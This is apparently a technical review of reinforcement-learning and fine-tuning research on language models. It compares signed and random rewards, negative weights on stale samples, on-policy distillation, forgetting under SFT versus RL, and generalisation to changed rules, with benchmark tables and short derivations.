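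| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct 0.1, wrong −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, although no response ever had a positive weight. Training on correct answers alone raised it by 10.9 points but cost 5.7 points of pass@256. From four attempts upwards, the model did worse on MATH than before training. (The AIME column for pass@256 is less informative, because the exam has 30 problems and the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 is two of them.)

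Zhu and colleagues explain the result by how a single sample changes the logits. Rewarding C lowers the logits of all other answers, including any that are also correct. Penalising A changes the logits by (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1), so the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities. This is correct for each sample, but the two schemes are identical when averaged over samples, so the explanation must depend on batches being finite. The variance table suggests a possible mechanism. Because this model usually solves MATH problems, correct-only training keeps making random changes among its correct answers until a few of them dominate, whereas wrong-only training stops updating on a problem once the model reliably solves it.

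If this is right, the order should reverse on tasks where the model usually fails. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found something like this. Where the model was strong, training on either only correct or only wrong samples recovered most of the gain from full-signal DAPO. On logic problems where it was weak, correct-only training was consistently better.

Wrong-only training also deteriorates if it goes on for hundreds of steps. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by giving correct answers a weight of 0.1, as in the last row of the table. These weights are still the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, multiplied by 1.1 and reduced by a baseline of 1.

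Another difficulty is that a negative weight on a whole response also penalises whatever was good in it. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much useful material a wrong response can contain, though it used responses from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 instead of the model's own. After SFT on 19,000 R1 responses with wrong final answers, Qwen2.5-14B scored 31.67 points higher on AIME 2024 than its standard instruction-tuned version. It was only 5–10% behind a copy trained on correct responses to the same prompts.

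### Random and false rewards

If a coin toss decides the reward, the weight doesn't depend on the response, so the average policy gradient is zero. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained using GRPO with random rewards. It gained 24.1 points from rewards for matching a wrong answer, 13.8 from rewards for putting the answer in the required format, and 29.1 from rewards for correct answers.

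*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the probability ratio, clipping never blocks an upward push on a token with probability 0.9, but it blocks downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to raise the probability of tokens that are already likely. On this account, training strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help.

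The gains didn't carry over well. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen may have already seen the test. The review reports that, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also trained Qwen on newly generated calculations that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and false ones produced little or none.

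Contamination may not fully explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival explanation based on the strength of the model. Supporters of this explanation argue that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that, on training data believed to be uncontaminated, clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the entropy of the responses. The review leaves the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

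*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that contained random tokens instead of questions. The tokens appeared either alone or after an instruction to solve the maths problem, and accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two conditions. The paper proposes that the instruction elicits useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. In another test, two checkpoints trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The same samples and weights can therefore have different effects on different starting models.

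Gains on Qwen are also hard to measure because its baseline score varies between evaluations. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on MATH-500 in Xiong and colleagues' evaluation and 69.0% in Chen and colleagues'. That gap is larger than the gain from random rewards. The prompt alone can make a large difference. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by Shao and colleagues, reports an irrelevant prompt that raises the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt.

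I therefore trust the experiments on signed weights more when they include another model family. Xiong and colleagues also tested Llama, and RAFT++ beat Reinforce there too.

### Negative weights on stale samples

Negative weights become dangerous on a frozen batch because, as explained earlier, the −log π(A) term for a penalised answer A has no upper limit. Suppose A made up 70% of the batch and has a weight of −1, and the other answers have a weight of 0. The table shows how hard the update pushes down A's logit:

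| Current probability of A | Frozen batch | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.001 |

With fresh samples, the push against A is π(A) × (1 − π(A)), which shrinks as A becomes rare. On the frozen batch it is 0.7 × (1 − π(A)), which grows as A becomes rare. Training on the frozen batch therefore keeps changing the model's parameters to suppress A even after the model has stopped giving that answer, and the model uses those same parameters to produce its other text.

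The capped importance ratio that Le Roux and colleagues put on negative weights, in the method they call TOPR, restores the right-hand column for A. In terms of the ratio u = π(A)/π_old(A), the penalty is proportional to u when u is below 1 and to 1 + log u above it. Since the penalty can't fall below zero, the objective has an upper limit. Le Roux and colleagues also prove that one can't keep even a small minimum weight on negative responses. With a minimum ratio of 0.01, for instance, the logarithm returns as soon as u drops below 0.01, and the objective is unlimited again. (NFT's formula has a similar safeguard, because its weight on a wrong response also shrinks to zero as the response disappears.)

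Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They sampled 16 responses to each training problem from the base model, then trained for one pass over those responses with rewards of 1 and −1 and no KL penalty. REINFORCE without importance ratios improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its responses lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed to find the answer. PPO stopped improving because clipping removed most of the samples from the update. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on only the correct responses was stable but ended well below TOPR.

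Truncating the ratio isn't always necessary. Ordinary importance sampling did as well as TOPR in the default set-up, where about a third of the responses were wrong and the software limited the size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues used 60% wrong responses and relaxed that limit, TOPR still improved the model, but ordinary importance sampling made it worse, raising the share of invalid responses from 12% to 31%.

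They also varied the balance between correct and wrong responses. Subtracting a baseline c changes the weight on correct responses from 1 to 1 − c and the weight on wrong responses from −1 to −(1 + c). If half the responses are correct and c is 0.8, the weights are 0.2 and −1.8, so correct responses supply 10% of the total weight. TOPR worked best when correct responses supplied between 10% and 20%, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues' weights of 0.1 and −1 also put more weight on wrong responses, though their samples were much fresher.

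Choosing which samples to train on had a similar effect. In a multi-round run, Le Roux and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, when correct responses were still scarce.

### A weight for every token

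A verifier gives one score for a whole response. A teacher model can instead score each token of the student's response, a method that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023 as generalised knowledge distillation. Researchers now usually call it on-policy distillation. The aim is to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the student π and the teacher π_T:

KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σ π(y) × [log π(y) − log π_T(y)]

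Both π(y) and log π(y) depend on the student's parameters, so the gradient has two parts:

−∇KL = Σ ∇π(y) × [log π_T(y) − log π(y)] − Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

The last sum is zero, since it is the policy gradient with a constant weight. Replacing ∇π with π∇log π in the other part gives

−∇KL = E over y from π of [ (log π_T(y) − log π(y)) × ∇log π(y) ]

This is a policy gradient. The weight is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and training treats it as a constant. Since both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, the weight also splits into one term per token:

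wₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Strictly, each token's weight should be the sum of its own term and all later ones, because the choice of token affects how much the student and teacher disagree afterwards. Earlier terms drop out on average, like a baseline. *Distill Where You Fail* keeps only the token's own term, which is simpler and less noisy but ignores later effects.

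This helps with the problem Thinking Machines pointed out, that a low score for answering 21 doesn't show where the mistake was. Suppose a student working on 5 + 2 × 3 begins with 5 + 2 = 7, and it gives that step probability 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.01. The weight on that step is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1. Both models would probably then multiply by 3 and write 21, so the later weights are close to zero, whereas a verifier would have penalised all the steps equally.

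The weights are negative on average, because their expected value is −KL(π ‖ π_T). This average does not change the expected gradient, since it could be subtracted as a baseline, but it adds noise, just as a weight of −1 does on a prompt where every sample is wrong. *Distill Where You Fail* instead treats the negative average as a defect that suppresses most of what the student writes.

A more basic limitation is that the objective is optimized when the student matches the teacher, including its mistakes. The teacher also has to score continuations of text that it might never have generated itself, and its probabilities there may be a poor guide.

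*Distill Where You Fail* compared distillation with GRPO, both on the student's own samples. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks:

| Student | Task | No training | Distillation | GRPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Maths | 33.96 | 47.67 | 51.57 | 51.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Code | 40.01 | 53.76 | 60.03 | 64.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 44.69 | 61.78 | 64.94 | 63.37 |
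| Qwen3-4B | Code | 59.08 | 69.65 | 71.56 | 79.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths | 23.75 | 25.17 | 27.41 | 27.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Code | 39.72 | 44.89 | 51.91 | 61.55 |

GRPO did better than distillation in every row of the results table, even though it received only one score per response. The paper says that simply adding the two signals makes training worse, but its results support this only for mathematics on the two Qwen3 students. On code, the combination beat GRPO by 4.5 to 9.6 points.

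The teacher's weights helped most on problems where the verifier's scores gave GRPO nothing to learn from. With distillation alone, the 1.7B student did better on mathematics when it trained only on the 9,000 problems it had failed all eight times than when it trained on all 57,000. It did better still when it trained only on the roughly 2,000 of these that the teacher always solved. The paper's full method therefore uses GRPO where the scores differ and the teacher's weights where every response is wrong. With the 1.7B student, this method reached 55.39 on mathematics and 67.11 on code. But it also runs SFT on the teacher's correct solutions to the failed problems, so not all of that gain comes from weighting the student's own samples.

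## Experiments on forgetting: own samples against demonstrations

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do. Experiments on this forgetting come closest to directly testing the effect of where the training samples come from. Researchers train the same model on the same prompts, using either demonstrations or the model's own responses, and then measure how much its scores on unrelated benchmarks fall.

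### The same model trained many ways

How much a model forgets can depend on how much it learns, so a single run of each method proves little. *RL's Razor* trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the methods at equal performance on the new task. The language-model experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek's R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the researchers kept only responses with the right answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

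The researchers varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 16 to 128 across the SFT runs. For each method, they then found the best average score on the old benchmarks among runs at each level of skill on the new task.

As the model improved, this score hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some old abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT. The gap between reinforcement learning and SFT also appeared in a robot policy that learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers.

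### What predicts forgetting

To find out what causes forgetting, *RL's Razor* used a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, while one SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

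They compared several measures of how much the network had changed. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL from the starting network, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL from the starting network, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
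| Size of the change in parameters | 0.34–0.58 |

SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. With either method, the network forgot more when training moved its answers further from where they started. In the language models, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, which is still high but leaves more room for other causes.

The digit task also allowed two more direct tests. For each picture, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct labels closest to the starting network's by removing the digits of the wrong parity and rescaling the rest. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network that reinforcement learning had already trained matched that network on both tasks. In this setting, a fixed dataset can do as well as fresh sampling if it contains the right labels. *RL's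 Razor* did not repeat either test on a language model.

### The theorem and its conditions

*RL's Razor* explains the low KL with a theorem. If rewards are 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π0). The proof treats training as repeated filtered self-training, where each round fits the model as closely as possible to its own correct responses.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses and an exponential family of policies that give every response nonzero probability. It also assumes that the family contains a policy that is always correct. Taken literally, these assumptions conflict, because a policy that gives wrong answers nonzero probability is sometimes wrong, so the result can only describe a limit. The theorem also requires each fit to be exact, or the errors across all fits to have a finite sum. The paper acknowledges that neural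 networks do not generally form such a family.

Plain gradient steps on the logits do not meet the condition on errors. In the earlier question with two correct answers, B and C, suppose the wrong answer A has fallen to a small probability a. With a step size of 1, the next update lowers A's logit by about a and raises that of the leading correct answer by about a. A's probability therefore falls by about 2a² per step, so after t steps it is roughly 1/(2t). The error of the fit is about the same size, since a single small step leaves most of A's probability in place. The sum of these errors, roughly 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, grows without limit, so the theorem does not apply, and B continues to displace C.

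Policy gradient can still stay closer to the base model than SFT does, even when it misses the closest solution. The table follows tiny, exact steps on the three logits until each model is 99% accurate, starting from probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Policy at 99% accuracy | A (wrong) | B | C | KL(π0 ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 2.62 | 1.14 |
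| Policy gradient | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 2.71 | 1.35 |
| SFT on an expert who writes B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.93 | 1.51 |
| SFT on an expert who writes C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.38 | 2.17 |

The theorem is about minimising the reverse KL (last column), but the forward KL predicted forgetting best. If a model can represent any distribution, the same policy minimises both at a given accuracy. That policy keeps the correct responses in their original proportions relative to one another, and does the same for the wrong responses. A real network may be unable to represent it, and minimising the forward KL can then give a different policy from minimising the reverse KL.

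### Source or negative weights

GRPO differs from SFT in at least two ways. It samples from the current model, and it gives wrong responses negative weights. Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less. *RL's Razor* reports that they attributed this to the negative examples, while *Retaining by Doing* reports that they attributed it to the implicit regularising effect of a particular advantage estimator.

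*RL's Razor* separated the two differences by training on chemistry with four methods:

| | No negative weights | Negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current model | REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO trains on pairs of responses from other models, raising the probability of the correct response relative to the wrong one. REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. At the same accuracy, GRPO and REINFORCE, which sample from the current model, also had a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. The test covers one model and one task, and SimPO's loss differs from GRPO's in other ways, but it is still good evidence that a method can avoid most forgetting without negative weights.

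*Retaining by Doing* supports this with larger models and other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each learned to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or combine numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The SFT demonstrations came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each cell gives the points gained on the new task, followed by the average points lost on the others, so a negative loss is an improvement:

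| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

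REINFORCE used the plain reward, without an advantage. Its low forgetting when Llama was trained on Countdown is weak evidence, since the model gained only 7.5 points. The MMLU results are more convincing, because REINFORCE gained almost as much as SFT with no forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval.

*Retaining by Doing* also looks at why a mode-seeking method would preserve old abilities. In a simulation with bell curves, one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. A policy with a single peak had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and it lost slightly more of its overlap with the old peak under reverse KL (0.70) than under forward KL (0.64). A policy that started with two peaks could move one and leave the other alone. Reverse KL then kept the old peak nearly intact, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the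 overlap. Reverse KL's advantage shrank as the new task moved further from anything the policy already did. Under forward KL, the policy forgot at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn at 0.01, but the simulation didn't include any rates in between.

### How fresh the samples must be

*Retaining by Doing* found that filtered self-training, with samples drawn from a frozen copy of the base model, was not enough to prevent forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when trained this way on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on a larger model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO.

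The target distribution of training does not easily explain this result on its own. Filtering the base model's responses keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. This is the oracle distribution, and training on it caused the least forgetting in the digit task. Yet the Llama model trained on filtered responses reached a KL divergence of 39.3 from the base model, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, so it evidently did not end near that distribution. The researchers drew only five responses per prompt, and the model probably fitted those responses too closely instead of learning the distribution they came from.

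Drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the prompts helped a great deal. In the same paper, Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained this way matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on IFEval and MMLU with little or no forgetting. This could be because the samples came from a more recent version of the model, or because the model no longer trained repeatedly on the same few responses. Drawing new responses from the frozen base model for every pass would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

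SFT can also benefit from another run's samples. When *Retaining by Doing* trained a model on responses saved from a GRPO run, the model forgot only slightly more than the GRPO-trained model and gained slightly less. This setup reproduces less of the GRPO run than the exact replay described earlier, which would also copy the weights and the batch order.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) run ordinary SFT, save ten checkpoints along the way, and have each one answer the training prompts. They then return to the starting model and train it on a mixture of these saved answers and the original demonstrations, without checking whether the answers are right. The model can still learn from the answers because the later checkpoints have learned from the demonstrations and pass on some of that information in wording closer to the model's own. Khan and colleagues report that this method causes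 less forgetting than standard SFT or SFT on repeatedly refreshed samples, but more than reinforcement learning.

They attribute SFT's forgetting to the model drifting away from fixed labels, which raises the loss on held-out demonstrations. Their figures fit this explanation only in part. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned mathematics, its accuracy on a separate science benchmark fell from 66.9% to 45.2% over 5,000 steps, but about two-thirds of that drop came in the first 1,000 steps, while the held-out loss was still decreasing.

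### Learning from demonstrations on the model's own samples

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which two of the *RL's Razor* researchers later helped develop, applies on-policy training to a fixed set of demonstrations and needs neither a verifier nor a stronger teacher. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) explains how SDFT works.

The student model receives only the prompt and generates its own response. The teacher, a slowly changing copy of the same model, receives both the prompt and a demonstration. At each token of the student's response, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In one setting, each training step moves the teacher's parameters 1% of the way towards the student's.

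If the student starts 5 + 2 × 3 with 5 + 2 = 7, the teacher has the correct working in its context and may favour going back to fix the mistake. The target also stays fairly close to what the student already does, because the teacher is nearly the same model as the student.

The published description of SDFT gave the objective as reverse KL. The developers later clarified that their experiments used forward KL from the teacher to the student at each token, computed on text the student generated. The source of the samples can therefore be chosen separately from the direction of the KL.

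Comparing SDFT with SFT is more informative than comparing reinforcement learning with SFT, because SDFT and SFT start from the same demonstrations, while reinforcement learning also receives a reward. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source of the training samples, because SDFT also replaces the single correct token with a full distribution from a model close to the student.

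### Retuning SFT

Joshi and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had trained SFT too aggressively. They repeated an SDFT experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned to use software tools. One SFT run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. The gentler one used 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 16. The last two columns are among the six benchmarks in the average:

| Training | Tool use | Average of six old benchmarks | IFEval | MMLU |
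|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 71.76 |
| SFT, aggressive | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 70.48 |
| SFT, gentle | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 71.57 |
| SDFT | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 | 71.57 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and preserved about 9.3 points more of the old abilities. Anyone choosing a run only by its score on the new task would have picked the aggressive setting.

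The aggressive run did much worse at following instructions but almost as well on MMLU. Joshi and colleagues saw the same pattern more widely. At their highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on benchmarks that require a written response and by 3 to 8 points on those with fixed answer options. Some of what researchers record as forgetting may therefore be a loss of the ability to write a usable answer rather than of knowledge.

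They also retuned SFT in the set-up of *Retaining by Doing*, again changing only the learning rate and batch size. As before, each cell gives points gained on the new task and then average points lost elsewhere:

| Model and new task | SFT, aggressive | SFT, gentle | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.34 / 33.00 | 12.13 / −0.55 | 11.95 / 1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.56 / 25.92 | 18.16 / 1.60 | 21.39 / 1.97 |
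| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.32 / 24.00 | 6.23 / 2.72 | 8.65 / 0.09 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.25 / 20.77 | 24.61 / 3.88 | 21.60 / 0.26 |

On MMLU with the 8B model, gentle SFT closes the gap with GRPO. It turns a large loss into a slight improvement, and the model also learns more. GRPO is still better on MMLU with the 1B model. On IFEval, the 8B model learns more from GRPO than from gentle SFT, while the 1B model learns less from GRPO but also forgets less.

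It is unclear which learning rate the original SFT runs used. For the 8B model, *Retaining by Doing* gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, while Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released SFT script. The lower figure may describe only GRPO, for which they also used 5 × 10⁻⁶. They reproduced most of the reported forgetting at the higher rate, which suggests that the original runs are more likely to have used the script's rate.

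*Retaining by Doing* had already tried a smaller learning rate for self-training on filtered samples from the frozen model. This reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy even with more passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues reduced both the learning rate and the batch size. Two passes over 12,000 examples give about 190 updates at a batch size of 128 and 1,500 at 16, so the smaller steps had more chances to add up.

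### Which claims survive

The retuning shows that SFT on another model's text need not cause severe forgetting. It also weakens estimates of the sample source's effect that rely on aggressive SFT runs, including most of the gaps in *Retaining by Doing*. That paper's result for frozen self-samples has the same problem, because nobody has retuned those runs. On the 1B model, training on frozen self-samples lost 34.6 points when learning MMLU, while gentle SFT on a different model's responses lost only 2.7, so the age of the samples alone is unlikely to explain the larger loss.

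On-policy training still has an advantage when the new task requires a bigger change. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam and chose the settings that gave the best total of gain and retention. SFT gained 23.3 points on the exam questions and lost 9.9 on a wider set of old benchmarks, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With the loss limited to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points and SDFT 18.5. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe, though badly chosen settings harmed it too. On chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT was competitive, and SDFT's training took about 1.9 times as much computation.

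*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its sweep already included learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun it, but their results on the same chemistry dataset disagree with it. They found SFT settings for Qwen2.5-7B that gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 elsewhere, while *RL's Razor* reports substantial losses at high chemistry accuracy for the 3B, 7B and 14B models. Differences in the demonstrations or in how old abilities were scored might explain the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting that the SDFT experiments had reported on chemistry, and could not find the reason.

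The finding that KL divergence predicts forgetting could be right even if the source of the samples matters less than it seemed. Gentle SFT may work because it keeps the model's answers close to the base model's. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the parameter changes nor the training loss distinguished the runs that forgot badly from the others. In *RL's Razor*, too, parameter changes were poor predictors of forgetting. Measuring the KL divergence of the gentle and aggressive runs would test the explanation for gentle SFT more directly.

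Existing measurements give mixed support for KL as a predictor of forgetting. Across the runs in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variance in forgetting. For Llama 1B, GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while SFT on MMLU had a KL of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points. These runs used different tasks, and their KLs may differ partly because their responses differ in length. But within MMLU, training on frozen self-samples also produced a smaller KL and more forgetting than training on outside demonstrations.

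### Training states and internal circuits

Two small studies from 2026 look for explanations other than the distance between output distributions. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, emphasises the text that the model has in front of it when training corrects its next token. He trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on grade-school mathematics and measured forgetting on TruthfulQA and MMLU:

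| Training | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 | |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 0.0096 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 0.0109 |
| Distillation from the harsh SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 0.0109 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 | 0.0110 |

Mild SFT learned the most and hardly forgot, which agrees with the retuning results. The last three rows show almost the same drift but very different amounts of forgetting. Nie concludes that the source of the training contexts matters in a way that a single measure of distance does not capture. However, his drift measure compares surface features of the text, so it is weak evidence about KL.

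The student that learned from the damaged model outperformed it on all three tests. In that run, the student wrote the beginnings of responses and the teacher continued them. Nie takes this as a sign that a teacher can give good local advice even if its own complete answers are poor. However, a student that starts undamaged and copies only a little from a bad teacher would also outperform that teacher, and this student finished just 1.8 points above the base model in mathematics.

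In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learned to answer science questions. They looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that its answers depended on. The base model used 297 of its 576 heads. The model still used about 52% of these after SFT, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. A random set of heads, as large as the set the SFT model used, would include about 46% of the original ones, so the SFT figure is not far above chance.

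The reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, so this experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The result suggests that the second stage brought some of the original heads back into use, but it doesn't establish what reinforcement learning would have done from the base model. *RL's Razor* compared the two methods from the base model using a broader measure, the similarity of the model's internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. At similar accuracy on the new task, the similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

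Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the model trained with reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence from the base model, even though it forgot less. They present this as a problem for the KL explanation, but they measured KL on the old tasks. *RL's Razor* relates forgetting to KL on the new task, so both findings can be true.

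## Experiments on generalisation and new abilities

A model that has learned a new task may be able to handle changed versions of it, or only the exact version it was trained on. It may also have gained an ability it never had, or only become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers have asked whether these two differences depend on training the model on its own samples.

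### New rules for old tasks

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model combines the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through New York. In training it learns to turn "north" or "southeast", but in the test it has to turn "left" or "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model sees, by training on black cards and testing on red ones, or by testing on routes in other cities.

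Every run started from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT on the task. Chu and colleagues then spent equal amounts of computation on more SFT or on PPO:

| Test | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
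| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered the score in every row, and RL raised it. The sizes of the gains need cautious interpretation, because the two rows with new directions give the percentage of single moves that were right rather than of whole routes completed, and the last row comes from a benchmark of only 18 routes. With new directions and images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. In the last row, 77.8% is 14 routes and 16.7% is 3.

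The experiment gave RL and SFT equal computation, but it did not vary the source of the training samples, the reward and the amount of data separately. RL also had help that SFT lacked. In the card game, the model could try each hand up to five times and read the verifier's message after each failure. The reward depended on the kind of mistake, from −1 for a legal expression with the wrong total to −3 for an illegal one. In navigation, the verifier graded every move.

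Allowing more retries greatly increased the gain from RL. With the same computation, RL improved the score on new card values by 0.48 points with one verification step and by 5.99 points with ten.

Chu and colleagues tried richer demonstrations, which included failed attempts and the verifier's replies. SFT on these still lowered the score under the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than from its data. But face cards were worth 10 in all of that data, so nothing in training required the model to read the rule.

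### Varied prompts and worked solutions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model was ignoring the rule in the prompt. It used a "fake" version of the card game, in which the prompt gives a new value for the face cards but the scorer keeps using the old one. After SFT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68% on the fake version and 0% on the real one, where the scorer uses the new value. The model could still do the arithmetic, but it was applying the rule from training.

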